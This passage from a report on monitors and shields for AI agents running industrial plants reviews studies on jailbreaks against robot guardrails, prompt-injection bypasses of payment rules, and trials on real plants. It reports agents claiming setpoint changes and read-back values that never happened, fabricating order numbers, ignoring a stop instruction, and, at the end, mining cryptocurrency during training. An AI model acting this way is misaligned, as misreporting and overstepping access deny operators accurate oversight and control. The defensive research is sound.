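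The language model's two main jobs are to choose the state the plant should move to and to turn that choice into commands or new setpoints. Conventional software then runs the commands in a simulation that includes the fault. It checks that the plant reaches the intended state without breaking an interlock or leaving its operating range, that the recovery is quick enough, and that no valve or pump has to move faster than it can. If a plan fails, the model gets the reason and tries again. On the reactor, a fixed fallback takes over after five failed retries.

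The researchers ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models.

| Simulated fault | Successes with GPT-4.1-mini | Successes with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixer: pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Mixer: weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Mixer: clogging | 10 | 10 |
| Mixer: faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Mixer: leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: fouling that reduces cooling | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
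| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

A reactor run counts as a success only if the model's own plan passed the checks. If the fallback took over, the run counts as a failure, even if the plant kept running safely. The table therefore measures how useful the agents were, and a low number doesn't mean the plant was in danger. The study has no runs without the checks, so it doesn't show how many accidents they prevented. The runs with a stuck cooling valve offer some indirect evidence, because GPT-4.1-mini needed about two corrections on average before its plan passed, so its first plans were often unacceptable.

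On the mixer, GPT-4o-mini never omitted a device that the recovery needed, but with the weakened pump it also switched on devices it should not have, including the damaged pump. Of the 184 activations it ordered for that fault, 71 were wrong. The researchers suggest limiting the model to the devices in the chosen recovery plan, which amounts to an allowlist that changes with the plan.

Average run times ranged from 33 to 52 seconds, although a single model call took only two or three. With its inlet fully open, the invented tank gains about 1.7 cubic metres in 52 seconds. Its shield would have to allow for that volume, or the fallback would have to shut the inlet while the agent was still planning.

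GPT-4.1-mini handled all 50 faults on the mixer, but its true failure rate on the five types of fault tested could still be as high as 6 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. A more serious limitation is that the simulation can test a plan only against faults that engineers have already modelled. The plant in these experiments was also simulated, so the researchers didn't test what happens when the model doesn't match the real plant.

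### When the plant changes after the check

A correct check can be out of date by the time the command arrives. In *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026) describe an assembly station where a language model generates a command to restart a conveyor. This takes about a second, and an operator may then have to confirm the command. Meanwhile, somebody pauses the line to clear a jam. The restart command is still well formed, but it could now start the conveyor while a person is working on it.

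In one system, each command carries an expiry time and the conditions it relies on, such as "the line is running" and "the gripper is open". Software checks these conditions when the command arrives and again just before releasing it. The experiments compare making the last check in supervisory software with making it in the controller. Supervisory software usually works from a copy of the controller's data that lags slightly behind. The controller can make the check in the same 10-millisecond cycle in which it carries out the command.

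In the main test, the researchers paused a simulated line shortly after submitting a restart command. In a variant, they paused the line and resumed it before the command took effect.

| Last check before the restart | Restarts of a paused line | Restarts after a pause that had already ended |
|---|---|---|
| On a copy of the controller's data | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| In the controller: is the line running now? | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
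| In the controller: has the line's state changed since the earlier check? | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

All valid commands still went through. The zero counts follow from the design, so they mainly confirm that the software was built correctly. The count of 567 depends on when the researchers chose to pause the line, so a factory shouldn't expect half its restarts to go wrong. The length of the dangerous interval is more informative. A check on a copy missed at least half of the pauses at delays of 6 to 16 milliseconds after the command on a fast network, and 20 to 40 milliseconds on a local wireless one. Over a long-distance link, it missed at least half at delays of 160 to 200 milliseconds, the longest tested.

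The check in the table's last row uses a version number, which the controller raises whenever the line's state changes. The command carries the number that the earlier check read, and the controller refuses the command if its own number is now higher. This matters when something changes during a pause, for example because a worker opened a guard door and moved a part. However, the system first reads the number when the command arrives for checking, so it would miss a pause that began and ended while the model was still working, unless the agent received the version number along with the data it planned from.

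Version numbers can also make a monitor far too cautious. If the number rises λ times a second and the two readings are Δ seconds apart, the chance of refusing a valid command is roughly λΔ when λΔ is small. D'Agati and colleagues gave a controller three fast-changing values besides the state of the line. With one version number for everything, 37 percent of valid commands failed to run at 60 changes a second, and all of them failed at 300. With a version number that tracked only the line's state, the controller refused none of 800 valid commands at any of the tested rates.

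The monitor needs a further refinement for measurements such as pressure, which change constantly. In a test with recorded data from a hydraulic rig, it refused 37 percent of valid commands because the pressure had changed, although the pressure never crossed the limit. Raising the version number only when the condition "pressure below the limit" became true or false eliminated these refusals.

The system checks restarts but releases ordinary stops unchecked, because no check should delay a stop. It also cancels any earlier command still on its way to the same machine, which reduced the number of restarts that went out after the stop from 238 of 330 to zero. The plant's safety equipment handles emergency stops, which bypass the system.

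This matters more the longer commands wait. In a production log from one workshop, fewer than 1 percent of decisions were followed within a minute by a change in the relevant machine's state, except when the decision came just as the machine fell idle. For decisions that waited an hour, the share was between 5 and 43 percent, depending on how the workshop scheduled its work. A plant that holds an agent's unusual commands for human review should therefore check them again after approval.

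The monitor checks only the conditions attached to a command. When the sender left out the condition that the line must be running, the system released the restart after every pause. The problem went away when the operator required that condition for every restart, so on a real site the owners, not the agent, should set such conditions.

The controller also cannot check some conditions directly. A PLC can check in the same cycle whether pump 17 is running, but if the record that the pump is on loan to the neighbour is in an office database, the PLC has only a copy of it, and the gap remains. Checking takes little computing power. One core of a small embedded computer handled about 150 commands a second. However, all the controllers were software, and their commands moved no machinery.

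### Robots with hostile users

Unlike the two industrial experiments above, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) tested a monitor against deliberate attempts to get forbidden actions past it. The monitor, RoboGuard, is for robots that take instructions in plain language. The robot's owners write general rules, such as not harming people. A language model that never sees the user's request applies these rules to the robot's current map and writes precise constraints, for example that the robot may not drive to the spot where a person is standing. Conventional software then checks the robot's plan against the constraints and replaces the plan if it breaks one.

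The researchers tested the RoboGuard monitor on seven harmful tasks, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto somebody. They worded each task in ten ways and tried it in three kinds of simulated surroundings, for 210 trials per type of attack. The robot's own planner, based on GPT-4o, refused nearly all plain requests for harm. When attackers disguised their requests, up to 92.3 percent of the harmful plans went ahead without RoboGuard and 2.3 percent with it. Attackers who could see the monitor's internal state and adjust to it succeeded 5.2 percent of the time. A small test on a physical robot also suggested that RoboGuard blocks harmful plans.

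The robot also completed all ten harmless tasks with RoboGuard switched on, but these only involved finding objects and inspecting safe areas, so they barely test whether RoboGuard is too cautious in more delicate work. Each check took one call to a language model and about 4,300 tokens, the word fragments these models process. The researchers do not report the delay in seconds.

In RoboGuard, a model judges which constraints are needed and writes them, and software enforces them without error. The remaining failures therefore come from constraints that the model wrote badly or left out. In some trials, for example, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When the researchers removed the model's step-by-step reasoning, the success rate of attacks in one environment rose from 4.3 to 12.8 percent.

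The same division could suit the invented site. A model could read the rule "do not disturb the neighbours" together with the site's current records and list the machines that are off limits that day. The list would be no more accurate than the records, and Ravichandran and colleagues likewise warn that RoboGuard needs an accurate map.

RoboGuard approves a plan before the robot carries it out. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with monitoring that continues during the action. In 1,000 randomised simulated trials, the paper's system blocked 96.2 percent of unauthorised actions in advance, and the filters it was compared with, including one modelled on RoboGuard, did equally well. When conditions changed partway through a task, the filters detected none of the resulting violations, while continuous monitoring detected 61.3 percent and reduced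 the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100 to 22.2 percent.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Tests on robots and machines provide little evidence about an agent that rents computing power or contacts another company's systems. Experiments with software agents are more relevant because these agents send messages and spend money.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) fed recordings of past agent runs to a monitor. This study is separate from the simulations with three monitors by Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues. The monitor applied five general rules, each requiring earlier approval for one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device's settings.

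| Source of the recordings | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, office and banking tasks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70%) | 36 of 123 (29%) |
| STAC, attacks built from steps that look harmless one at a time | 347 of 483 (72%) | No harmless runs recorded |
| R-Judge, mixed records of agent behaviour | 71 of 301 (24%) | 44 of 270 (16%) |

The researchers checked the STAC result with four monitoring programs, one of which has a machine-checked proof of correctness. All four flagged the same number of runs, so the misses and false alarms come from the rules and the recordings.

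The main problem was that the recorded AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, because the user gives one instruction at the start and never gets another turn. The rule "no payment without approval" therefore flagged every payment. On the banking tasks, the five rules together caught 97.4 percent of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2 percent of harmless runs. The rules missed most R-Judge cases because the harm lay in the content of a message, which rules about types of action can't detect.

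A more specific rule, which allowed payments only to recipients already in the user's account data, worked better. Compared with flagging all payments, it cut false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless banking runs, while detection of attacks fell from 79.2 to 70.0 percent. The owners of the invented plant could similarly allow the agent to rent servers only from suppliers already in the company's accounts.

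Such a rule depends on the monitor's record of the past, and an attacker may be able to write to that record. The monitor initially accepted any text that looked like account data. An attacker who planted such text where the agent would read it could get past the rule in 94 percent of the payment runs it had flagged. The researchers then changed the rule to count a payee as known only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made. None of the tested tricks worked after that, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controlled the accounts database could still get past the monitor.

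In 52.4 percent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the monitor raised an alarm before the final harmful step, and in another 17.7 percent it raised one at that step. A shield could have blocked the harmful step in both groups. But a recording can't show what the agent would have tried next, and in Ray's tests with live agents, some attacks succeeded only when a shield was present.

### What a verifier costs on longer tasks

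Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, ran live agents on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline bookings or shop orders for a simulated customer. Two small open models, with 20 billion and 9 billion parameters, each worked through 165 tasks alone, with a verifier that applied general checks, and with a verifier that also had the company's written rules. The same model acted as both agent and verifier. Each setup was repeated three times, for a total of 2,970 runs.

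| Model and tasks | Completed, agent alone | Completed, verifier with rules | Completed without a violation, agent alone | Completed without a violation, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 20 billion, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| 9 billion, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| 9 billion, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

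Adding a verifier multiplied the text the models processed by 2.0 to 2.8, an overhead Sah and colleagues call the verifier tax. In most rows, the verifier changed the results very little.

Dantas and colleagues take their figure of 94 percent of unsafe actions blocked from this study. It refers to the larger model on the shop tasks and is hard to reconcile with the table. Sah and colleagues explain the gap by saying that the agents failed to find a permitted alternative after a refusal, but their other figures suggest a different explanation. The larger model used made-up customer or order numbers in 93.7 percent of its shop runs, yet the analysis of recovery lists only three safety refusals for it on those tasks. The experiment did let an action through after three refusals in a row, but in only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier. The verifier therefore probably missed most of the made-up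 numbers.

A verifier can't easily detect a made-up customer number by reading the proposed action, and here the verifier was the same model that had made the number up. Sah and colleagues propose an exact test instead, which would reject any number that didn't appear in the result of an earlier lookup. They didn't try it, but Kekatos and colleagues used nearly the same test for payees, and it worked on their recordings. On an industrial site, the equivalent test would reject any machine address or permit number that the agent didn't get from the plant's own records.

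Extra turns helped only up to a point. In a separate series of shop tasks, the larger model completed 3.2 percent with a limit of 15 turns and 5.2 percent with a limit of 30. Raising the limit as high as 80 brought no further gain, and almost all of the completed tasks involved violations. The smaller model, working alone on airline tasks, was slower and benefited from extra turns, completing 14.7 percent within 10 turns and 28.7 percent within 30.

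Runs with refusals succeeded much less often when they also had technical errors, such as a badly formed request to a tool. Runs with a verifier but neither problem succeeded 21.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.7 percent for runs with refusals alone and 7.7 percent for runs with both. Harder tasks may have caused more of both problems, so refusals may not explain the whole drop.

Both models are far weaker than those a plant could use in late 2026, so their low completion rates are a poor guide to current agents. Other benchmarks show a gap between finishing a task and finishing it safely. Dantas and colleagues cite one on which the best agent completed fewer than 40 percent of tasks while respecting every safety constraint, and another on which an agent designed for safety substantially narrowed the gap.

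### Missing faults, rare events and agents that adapt

A simulator makes it practical to run many trials. To show with 95 percent confidence that a monitor fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, testers need about 30,000 attempts without a failure. At 50 seconds each, that takes 17 days on one computer, or less than a day on 20. But all 30,000 runs share the simulator's errors. If the valve in a simulator of the invented tank always closes in 3 minutes, no number of runs will show what happens when wear slows it.

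Testers can simulate a fault such as a slow valve only if they have thought of it. The people who build the simulator often work from the same drawings and hazard analysis as the people who write the monitor's rules, so a hazard missing from the simulator is likely to be missing from the rules too. A separate team could choose the test faults, which would help find missed hazards, as a second hazard analysis would.

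The experiments are also short. In the fault-recovery study, each run dealt with one fault, and on τ-bench each run began with a fresh conversation and database. An agent that runs a plant for months might keep notes on which requests the monitor refuses, or its owners might retrain it on its own records. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists agents that change themselves and the monitoring of rare events among the open problems.

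The closest evidence on whether an agent could learn to get past its monitor comes from attacks adapted to RoboGuard. Each attack used 15 queries to a language model, and the success rate rose from 2.3 percent to at most 5.2 percent. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would have far more opportunities to learn what the monitor misses, even if nobody intended it to. Researchers could study this by letting one agent keep its memory through a simulated year of operation and counting the monitor's misses each month.

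## Trials and deployments on real plants

Trials on physical equipment expose a monitor to conditions that a simulator may leave out, such as an operator moving a valve while the agent is still planning. These trials are slow and expensive, so researchers may manage only a dozen runs, compared with hundreds in simulation. Companies have used AI controllers on much larger plants for years, but they mainly publish energy savings and very little about what their safeguards stopped.

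### Language-model agents on a working air-handling plant

In October 2026, Joo and Kim published the most detailed trial of a shield on a working plant. The plant, at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, supplies very dry air to a test chamber. A rotor filled with moisture-absorbing material dries the air to a frost point near −40 °C, and a chiller, heaters and a humidifier then bring it to the right temperature and humidity. A PLC runs this commercial equipment, and several research groups use the plant every day.

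The agents could change setpoints only through a safety layer, a shield made of fixed code that was the same in every run. It checks each command in this order:

1. Is the setpoint on the list allowed for this run?
2. Is the new value within the permitted range?
3. Has a person changed anything on the plant recently?
4. Does the change satisfy the guard that the plant's software applies to all automated changes? The guard has absolute limits, a maximum step, limits on the change per hour and in total, and a waiting time between changes.

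If the command passes, the layer writes the new value and reads it back from the plant. It records every command, including those it refuses. The third check keeps an agent from overriding an operator who has just stepped in, which an allowlist or a range limit can't do. But nobody else changed a setpoint during the trial, so this check never had to block a command.

Joo and Kim gave the agents two tasks. In eight runs, the agent had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber into a band between −24 and −21 °C. In the other six, it had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, and any rise between 0.3 and 0.9 °C counted as success. The agent could change only one setpoint in each run. It knew the goal but not which setpoint it could change or by how much, so it had to learn the limits from the layer's refusals. GLM-5.2, an open model with about 750 billion parameters, did both tasks, and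 OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol did only the dew-point task.

The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs reached it within 21 minutes of the first accepted command, and four of the six temperature runs did so in about an hour. The layer received 61 commands during these runs and refused 25 of them.

| Reason for the refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| Chilled-water setpoint, not allowed in this run | 11 |
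| Desiccant-rotor setpoint, not allowed in this run | 3 |
| Fan setpoint, not allowed in this run | 1 |
| Total change too large | 9 |
| Single step too large | 1 |

Nobody had told the agents which setpoint was allowed, and the plant's own documentation advises operators to adjust the chilled water together with the supply air. An agent that followed this advice would ask for a setpoint outside its limits, so the 15 refusals of this kind don't show that the agents were reckless. Telling them which setpoint was allowed would probably have prevented most of these refusals. The refusals do show how knowledge of a plant can lead an agent to request changes outside its limits. If the documents of the invented solvent plant explained that its steam pressure depends on a neighboring valve, a helpful agent might well try to adjust that valve.

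The refusals for total change have a different cause. The chamber warms by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C for each degree added to the supply air, and the guard allowed a total change of 3 °C in the supply air, enough to warm the chamber by about 0.5 °C. The agents could therefore reach the target band, but probably not the full 0.6 °C the researchers had asked for. One agent kept requesting further increases after it had reached the limit, and the run ended after five refusals in a row. Owners can avoid some of these refusals by checking that each goal is achievable within the monitor's limits.

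### Reports of changes that never happened

In at least four of the 14 runs, the agent described setpoint changes that it had not made. In one temperature run, it issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes in that time. For four of them, it also gave a value it had supposedly read back from the plant. The agent twice saw that the setpoint had not moved and blamed the plant.

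Joo and Kim also had two language models check the agents' factual claims against the evidence the agents had at the time. When the agents ran on GLM-5.2, between 24 and 68 percent of the claims in a run were unsupported. When they ran on gpt-5.6-sol, which read the plant's data at every turn, between 4 and 19 percent were. Putting the current readings into each prompt, and asking again when the agent answered without using a tool, seemed to reduce GLM-5.2's unsupported claims. They made up 31 to 38 percent of its claims in two runs with these measures and 47 to 59 percent in comparable runs without them, although the two runs with the measures were also shorter.

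A shield can't prevent this problem, because an agent that does nothing sends no command for it to refuse. If the plant had needed those five changes, an operator who relied on the agent's messages would have believed that everything was under control. Joo and Kim conclude that the layer's log, not the agent's account, should be the record of what happened. Other monitors shouldn't rely on the agent's reports either. A cap on computing, for example, should use the scheduler's meter rather than the agent's tally.

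Agents may also neglect safety information that they have to look up. In a separate test on recorded data, Joo and Kim gave agents a tool for searching the plant's journal of past incidents. The agents called it in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials, and two of the four models never called it. They used the same lessons when the researchers put them in the prompt. A rule in a manual therefore offers little protection unless somebody also puts it in the agent's prompt or, better, builds it into the monitor.

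### How far the 14 runs can be generalised

The trial covered one plant, where the temperature changes slowly. After a setpoint change, the chamber takes about three hours to complete 63 percent of the resulting temperature change, so people would have had plenty of time to correct a bad command. They would have very little time with the invented tank, which gains 2 cubic metres a minute.

Allowing only one setpoint per run also simplified the layer's checks. On many plants, two settings can each be within range but dangerous together, such as a high reactor temperature and a low coolant flow. A layer that checks each setpoint separately would accept both. The trial had no such combinations. It also had no runs without the layer, so it doesn't show whether any of the 25 refused commands would have caused damage.

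All setpoint changes during the runs went through the layer, but the agents apparently did not try to bypass it. The plant has other routes to its setpoints. One of the past incidents that Joo and Kim used as a test case was a series of setpoint changes from outside the agent's server. An agent with broader network access might find such a route.

### Trials on laboratory equipment

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, had language models hold the average temperature of two small heaters while a fan cooled one of them. Separate checks tested whether the proposed power settings were within range and would bring the temperature closer to the target. If a check failed, the model tried again. On the real heaters, the average error with GPT-3.5 was about 35 percent larger than with a PID controller, the standard automatic controller in industry.

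The simulation had partly hidden how long the model took to plan. GPT-3.5 took 34 seconds on average, and up to 73, to settle on an action for the real heaters, compared with an average of 12 seconds in simulation. The simulated heaters paused while the model planned, but the real ones kept warming under the previous command. Their readings then differed from what the model expected, which led to more retries and longer delays. A shield that requires a new plan after each refusal can therefore make the agent's data less accurate with every attempt.

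After a fixed number of attempts, the system applied the best action it had, apparently even if that action had not passed every check. That was acceptable for heaters limited to 0.3 watts, but a shield on an industrial plant would have to switch to a fallback instead. Vyas and Mercangöz include such a switch in their general design.

*An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes a filter for machines that process long sheets of material between rollers. A language model proposes changes to the controller, and each change must work safely in simulation before it reaches the hardware. The filter checks that the change respects safety limits, doesn't make control worse, and would keep the machine stable if its properties differed somewhat from those in the simulation. A limit on how fast the command may change protects the motors from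 sudden jolts.

Physicists have built a stricter gate for experiments on trapped ions, charged atoms held in place by electric fields. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026), an agent writes control programs, and a separate filter must authorise every call before it reaches the equipment. The designers mainly wanted to guard against honest mistakes and misleading text in logs, but they also tested the filter against a hostile agent. Penkov and colleagues, who compare the filter with their own system, report that these tests included 1,932 attack scripts and showed that some attacks could evade the stage that inspects code without running it. The filter approved all 631 legitimate calibration scripts. If these are typical of normal work, its false-block rate is below about 0.5 percent with 95 percent confidence.

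### Faults between the agent and the machine

Penkov and colleagues list 16 faults that they found while their agent ran the mirror-coating machine. They attribute none of them to the agent. Many were in the software and settings that connected it to the hardware, and several would matter to any monitor that has to stop a machine:

- The software accepted one form of device command, discarded it and logged nothing, so the sender believed that a power supply was on when it was off.
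- The command to abort a run returned at once, but the shutdown took about 30 seconds, and an open dialog box could hold it up until a person dismissed it.
- When a fault paused a run, no valve closed and the gas kept flowing, because nobody had defined a safe state for pauses.

The gas example had no fallback. Penkov and colleagues recommend reading the machine's state after every command, because a successful reply means only that the software received the request.

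The safety checks did not catch two of the trial's failures because neither involved a forbidden action. The agent completed one full run on an empty holder after an operator forgot to load the glass. It also made two mirrors whose layers were about 20 percent too thick, because the calibration data were wrong. After the researchers gave it the measurements, it reduced the error to 2.3 percent and then to 0.8 percent.

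The agent, which ran first on Claude Opus 5 and then on Claude Fable 5.1, also gave inaccurate reports. For example, it said that part of a layer had been deposited in a run that deposited nothing. These errors did no harm because people entered all the measurements in a record the agent could not access. In another case, the control software rejected three uploads because an operator had left it in local mode. The agent had instructions to stop when this happened, but it kept checking whether the mode had changed.

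Penkov discloses owning the company that sells the control software. This is some reason for caution about the praise for the safety design, but it also makes the long list of faults in the company's product more credible.

### Google's data centres

Industry gave AI direct control of equipment well before language models could use tools. In 2016, Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the fans, pumps and chillers that cool Google's data centres. Operators decided whether to follow each recommendation. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), the system saved about 40 percent of the energy used for cooling. In 2018, Google let the system apply its own settings.

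*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the AI control system worked. Every five minutes, software in the cloud read thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and chose the best action within its safety limits. The data centre's own control system then checked the action against a second set of limits before carrying it out. The paper lists eight safety mechanisms, which operated at different times.

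| When they worked | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Before an action | The AI discarded actions it was unsure about; the cloud software and the local control system each checked the action |
| During AI control | Continuous monitoring for broken limits; constant communication between the cloud and the site |
| When AI control had to end | An automatic switch to a neutral state; a smooth transfer; conventional control rules as a backup; human override at any time |

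The check by the local control system was the most independent of these. The AI's estimate of its own uncertainty was the least independent, because a wrong output will pass this check if the AI assigns it low uncertainty. The backup had the same role as the simple controller in the Simplex architecture.

Google also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, and accepted smaller savings as a result. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12 percent to about 30 percent. These are Google's own figures, and Gamble and Gao don't report how often the local system rejected an action or an operator took over.

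### A distillation column in Japan

The longest-running case is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where a column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two of the column's valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible. The plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, and the automation company Yokogawa gave this task to a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward.

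Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that engineers first trained the controller in a simulator built from plant data. For the next six months, it only made recommendations, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the control system. In January 2022, the controller began operating the valves directly and ran them for 35 days without a manual takeover. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had officially adopted it after a test of almost a year. By 2026, it had run for more than four years, and the plant reported steam savings of about 40 percent and no problems caused by the model.

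Fixed rules limit what the controller can do, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks still work independently of it. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the AI "was never the only safety barrier". Operators can also switch the AI off and return to the normal control system.

The off switch may be less reliable than it sounds, because operators can hesitate to use it. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's production team recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether it was all right to stop the AI. They were nervous because the controller was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Nothing went wrong, but asking permission delays the stop. Plant owners could avoid this delay by telling operators in advance that they may always stop the AI without giving a reason.

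Even a four-year trial is too short to establish that serious failures are very rare. If failures occur at a constant rate, four years with no failures rules out only rates above about 0.75 a year, at 95 percent confidence. A plant that wants no more than one accident in 1,000 years still has to rely on its alarms, interlocks and safety instrumented systems. The results come from the plant's owner and from Yokogawa, which sells the controller and sponsored Control Global's coverage.

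### New deployments in 2025 and 2026

Several companies have announced larger or more ambitious projects since then. Yokogawa (2025) reported that several of its learning controllers now run part of a gas plant owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) covers a trial in the petrochemical industry. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* describes a more cautious project in Europe, and its *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents* reports on agents still in development.

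| Project | What the AI does | Protection outside the AI | Who reports the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aramco, Fadhili gas plant, October 2025 | Controls the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas | Safety functions of the existing control system | Yokogawa, the supplier |
| Borouge, Ruwais, January 2026 | Ran a proof of concept for autonomous operation during live production | Not described in the announcement | Borouge and its supplier, Honeywell |
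| Evonik Oxeno, Marl and Antwerp, November 2026 | Recommends operating conditions | Operators review recommendations before making changes | Evonik |
| Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE, October 2026 | Would recommend or start corrective actions | People would keep control of critical decisions | No results yet |

At Fadhili, Yokogawa again started with a simulator and then extended the AI's control in three phases. The company reports that the unit uses 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gases, and about 5 percent less electricity. A detailed evaluation was still under way when it reported these figures. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* adds that the plant's interlocks remained intact. Borouge's figures, such as a 20 percent reduction in downtime, are estimates of what the technology could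 achieve.

For now, operators at Evonik are still the last check before a change is made. The company reports that daily steam use at one distillation process fell by an average of 6 percent after it introduced a dashboard based on the models. It is developing a way to send the models' results straight to the control system. Once that works, a person will no longer review each change by default, so the limits that operators now apply from experience will have to be written into a monitor as explicit rules.

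None of these companies has published how many commands its limits blocked, so their results provide little evidence of how well the safeguards work. The reported energy savings would be the same whether a monitor never had to act or prevented an accident every week. Plants could publish such counts without revealing much about their processes, as Joo and Kim did.

The controllers at Yokkaichi and Google also have far fewer options than an AI agent with tools. The one at Yokkaichi sets two valves and can't send an email, start a machine at another company or rent a server, so its owners never needed an allowlist or a cap on computing. Its record is encouraging for limits on a physical process, such as the level in the invented tank, but provides no evidence about allowlists or computing caps. So far, agents with such tools rarely control industrial machines. TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents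 are not autonomous equipment*, from July 2026, reports that they mostly coordinate work, such as assigning technicians or checking data, and that few have reached production.

### What the government guidance asks for

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC is voluntary and more cautious than some of these projects. The agencies warn about using language models in safety decisions, partly because the models tend to produce plausible but false information. The made-up read-back values in Joo and Kim's trial are an example. Their safety layer is consistent with the guidance because fixed code makes every decision to allow or refuse. Using a language model as a judge, as in Ray's tests, would be hard to reconcile with the guidance wherever a wrong decision could injure somebody.

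The agencies also advise owners to limit AI control of equipment without a person in the loop. Problems can escalate before operators notice them, and a slow AI system may miss the plant's deadlines. The advice leaves owners to decide how much control to allow. Approving every action can take a lot of work. A system like Google's, which acts every five minutes, would need 288 approvals a day, enough that operators could start approving actions out of habit. The six months of human review at Yokkaichi suggest a compromise in which people check every action at first and later only the exceptions. The agencies similarly suggest using safety thresholds and readings from other sensors to decide when a person has to step in.

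Under the guidance, owners should have a way to return any AI-run process to conventional automation or manual control. They should define in advance how poor the AI's output may become before this happens. Their existing safety procedures should also cover the AI's possible failures, including how to bypass or replace it. Google's system could fall back on its conventional rules to run the cooling without the AI.

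At Yokkaichi, the fallback depends more on people. The conventional control system could never handle the two valves well, so operators adjusted them by hand. If the AI fails, operators have to take over a task that once needed attention every 15 minutes and that some of them may not have done for years. The agencies warn about this loss of skill and advise plants to keep their staff able to run the process manually. Regular practice shifts with the AI switched off would be one way to do that, and would also show whether the fallback still works.

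The guidance also recommends logging the AI's decisions under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. Otherwise an investigator may not be able to tell whether an agent or an operator changed a setpoint. Penkov and colleagues already do this in their laboratory notebook.

### Standards for AI and functional safety

Engineers use functional-safety standards to decide how reliable a protective system must be and how to demonstrate that reliability. BSI, the British standards body, says the existing general standards do not fully cover AI. The US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, say that current international AI standards are mostly written for office computing and that AI systems may not meet the safety requirements of industrial plants.

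ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers three uses of AI: as part of a safety function, to control equipment that conventional safety functions protect, and to help engineers design safety functions. An AI agent with a conventional shield or safety instrumented system falls under the second use. A shield that uses a language model as its judge would fall under the first, where engineers have to justify the reliability of the AI itself.

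The report describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series of technical specifications is meant to add them. According to the German standards body DIN's entry for the first part, *Artificial intelligence*, it contains requirements for the same three uses, to be applied together with existing functional-safety standards. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Manufacturers who sell in Europe may therefore have to comply with the new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, before they have much practical experience with these specifications.

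Functional-safety standards address harm to people, property and the environment from malfunctioning equipment. They should therefore help with the invented plant's tank, and perhaps with commands that start a machine next door. An agent that rents 600 GPUs without permission injures nobody, so a plant could meet every functional-safety requirement and still have no working limit on how much computing power its agent can rent.

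## Incident reports: AI agents that took compute or reached outside systems

AI agents have already used computing power for unapproved purposes and broken into other companies' systems, without being instructed to do either. Most of these agents were in training or taking tests at the companies that built them, and none of the incidents involved industrial equipment. Few agents with network access and budgets control machines yet, so the lack of industrial cases is little evidence about the risk at a plant. The incidents are relevant to the invented plant's allowlist and its cap on computing, two limits that trials on real plants have hardly tested.

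### GPUs that mined cryptocurrency

In *Let It Flow* (2025), the ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team, a group linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes how it trained ROME, an open-source agent that writes and runs code. The agent practised on cloud servers with GPUs. Each task ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own limits on network access. During training, the agent used some of the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection from a cloud server to an outside machine. Neither action was part of its tasks or needed to complete them.

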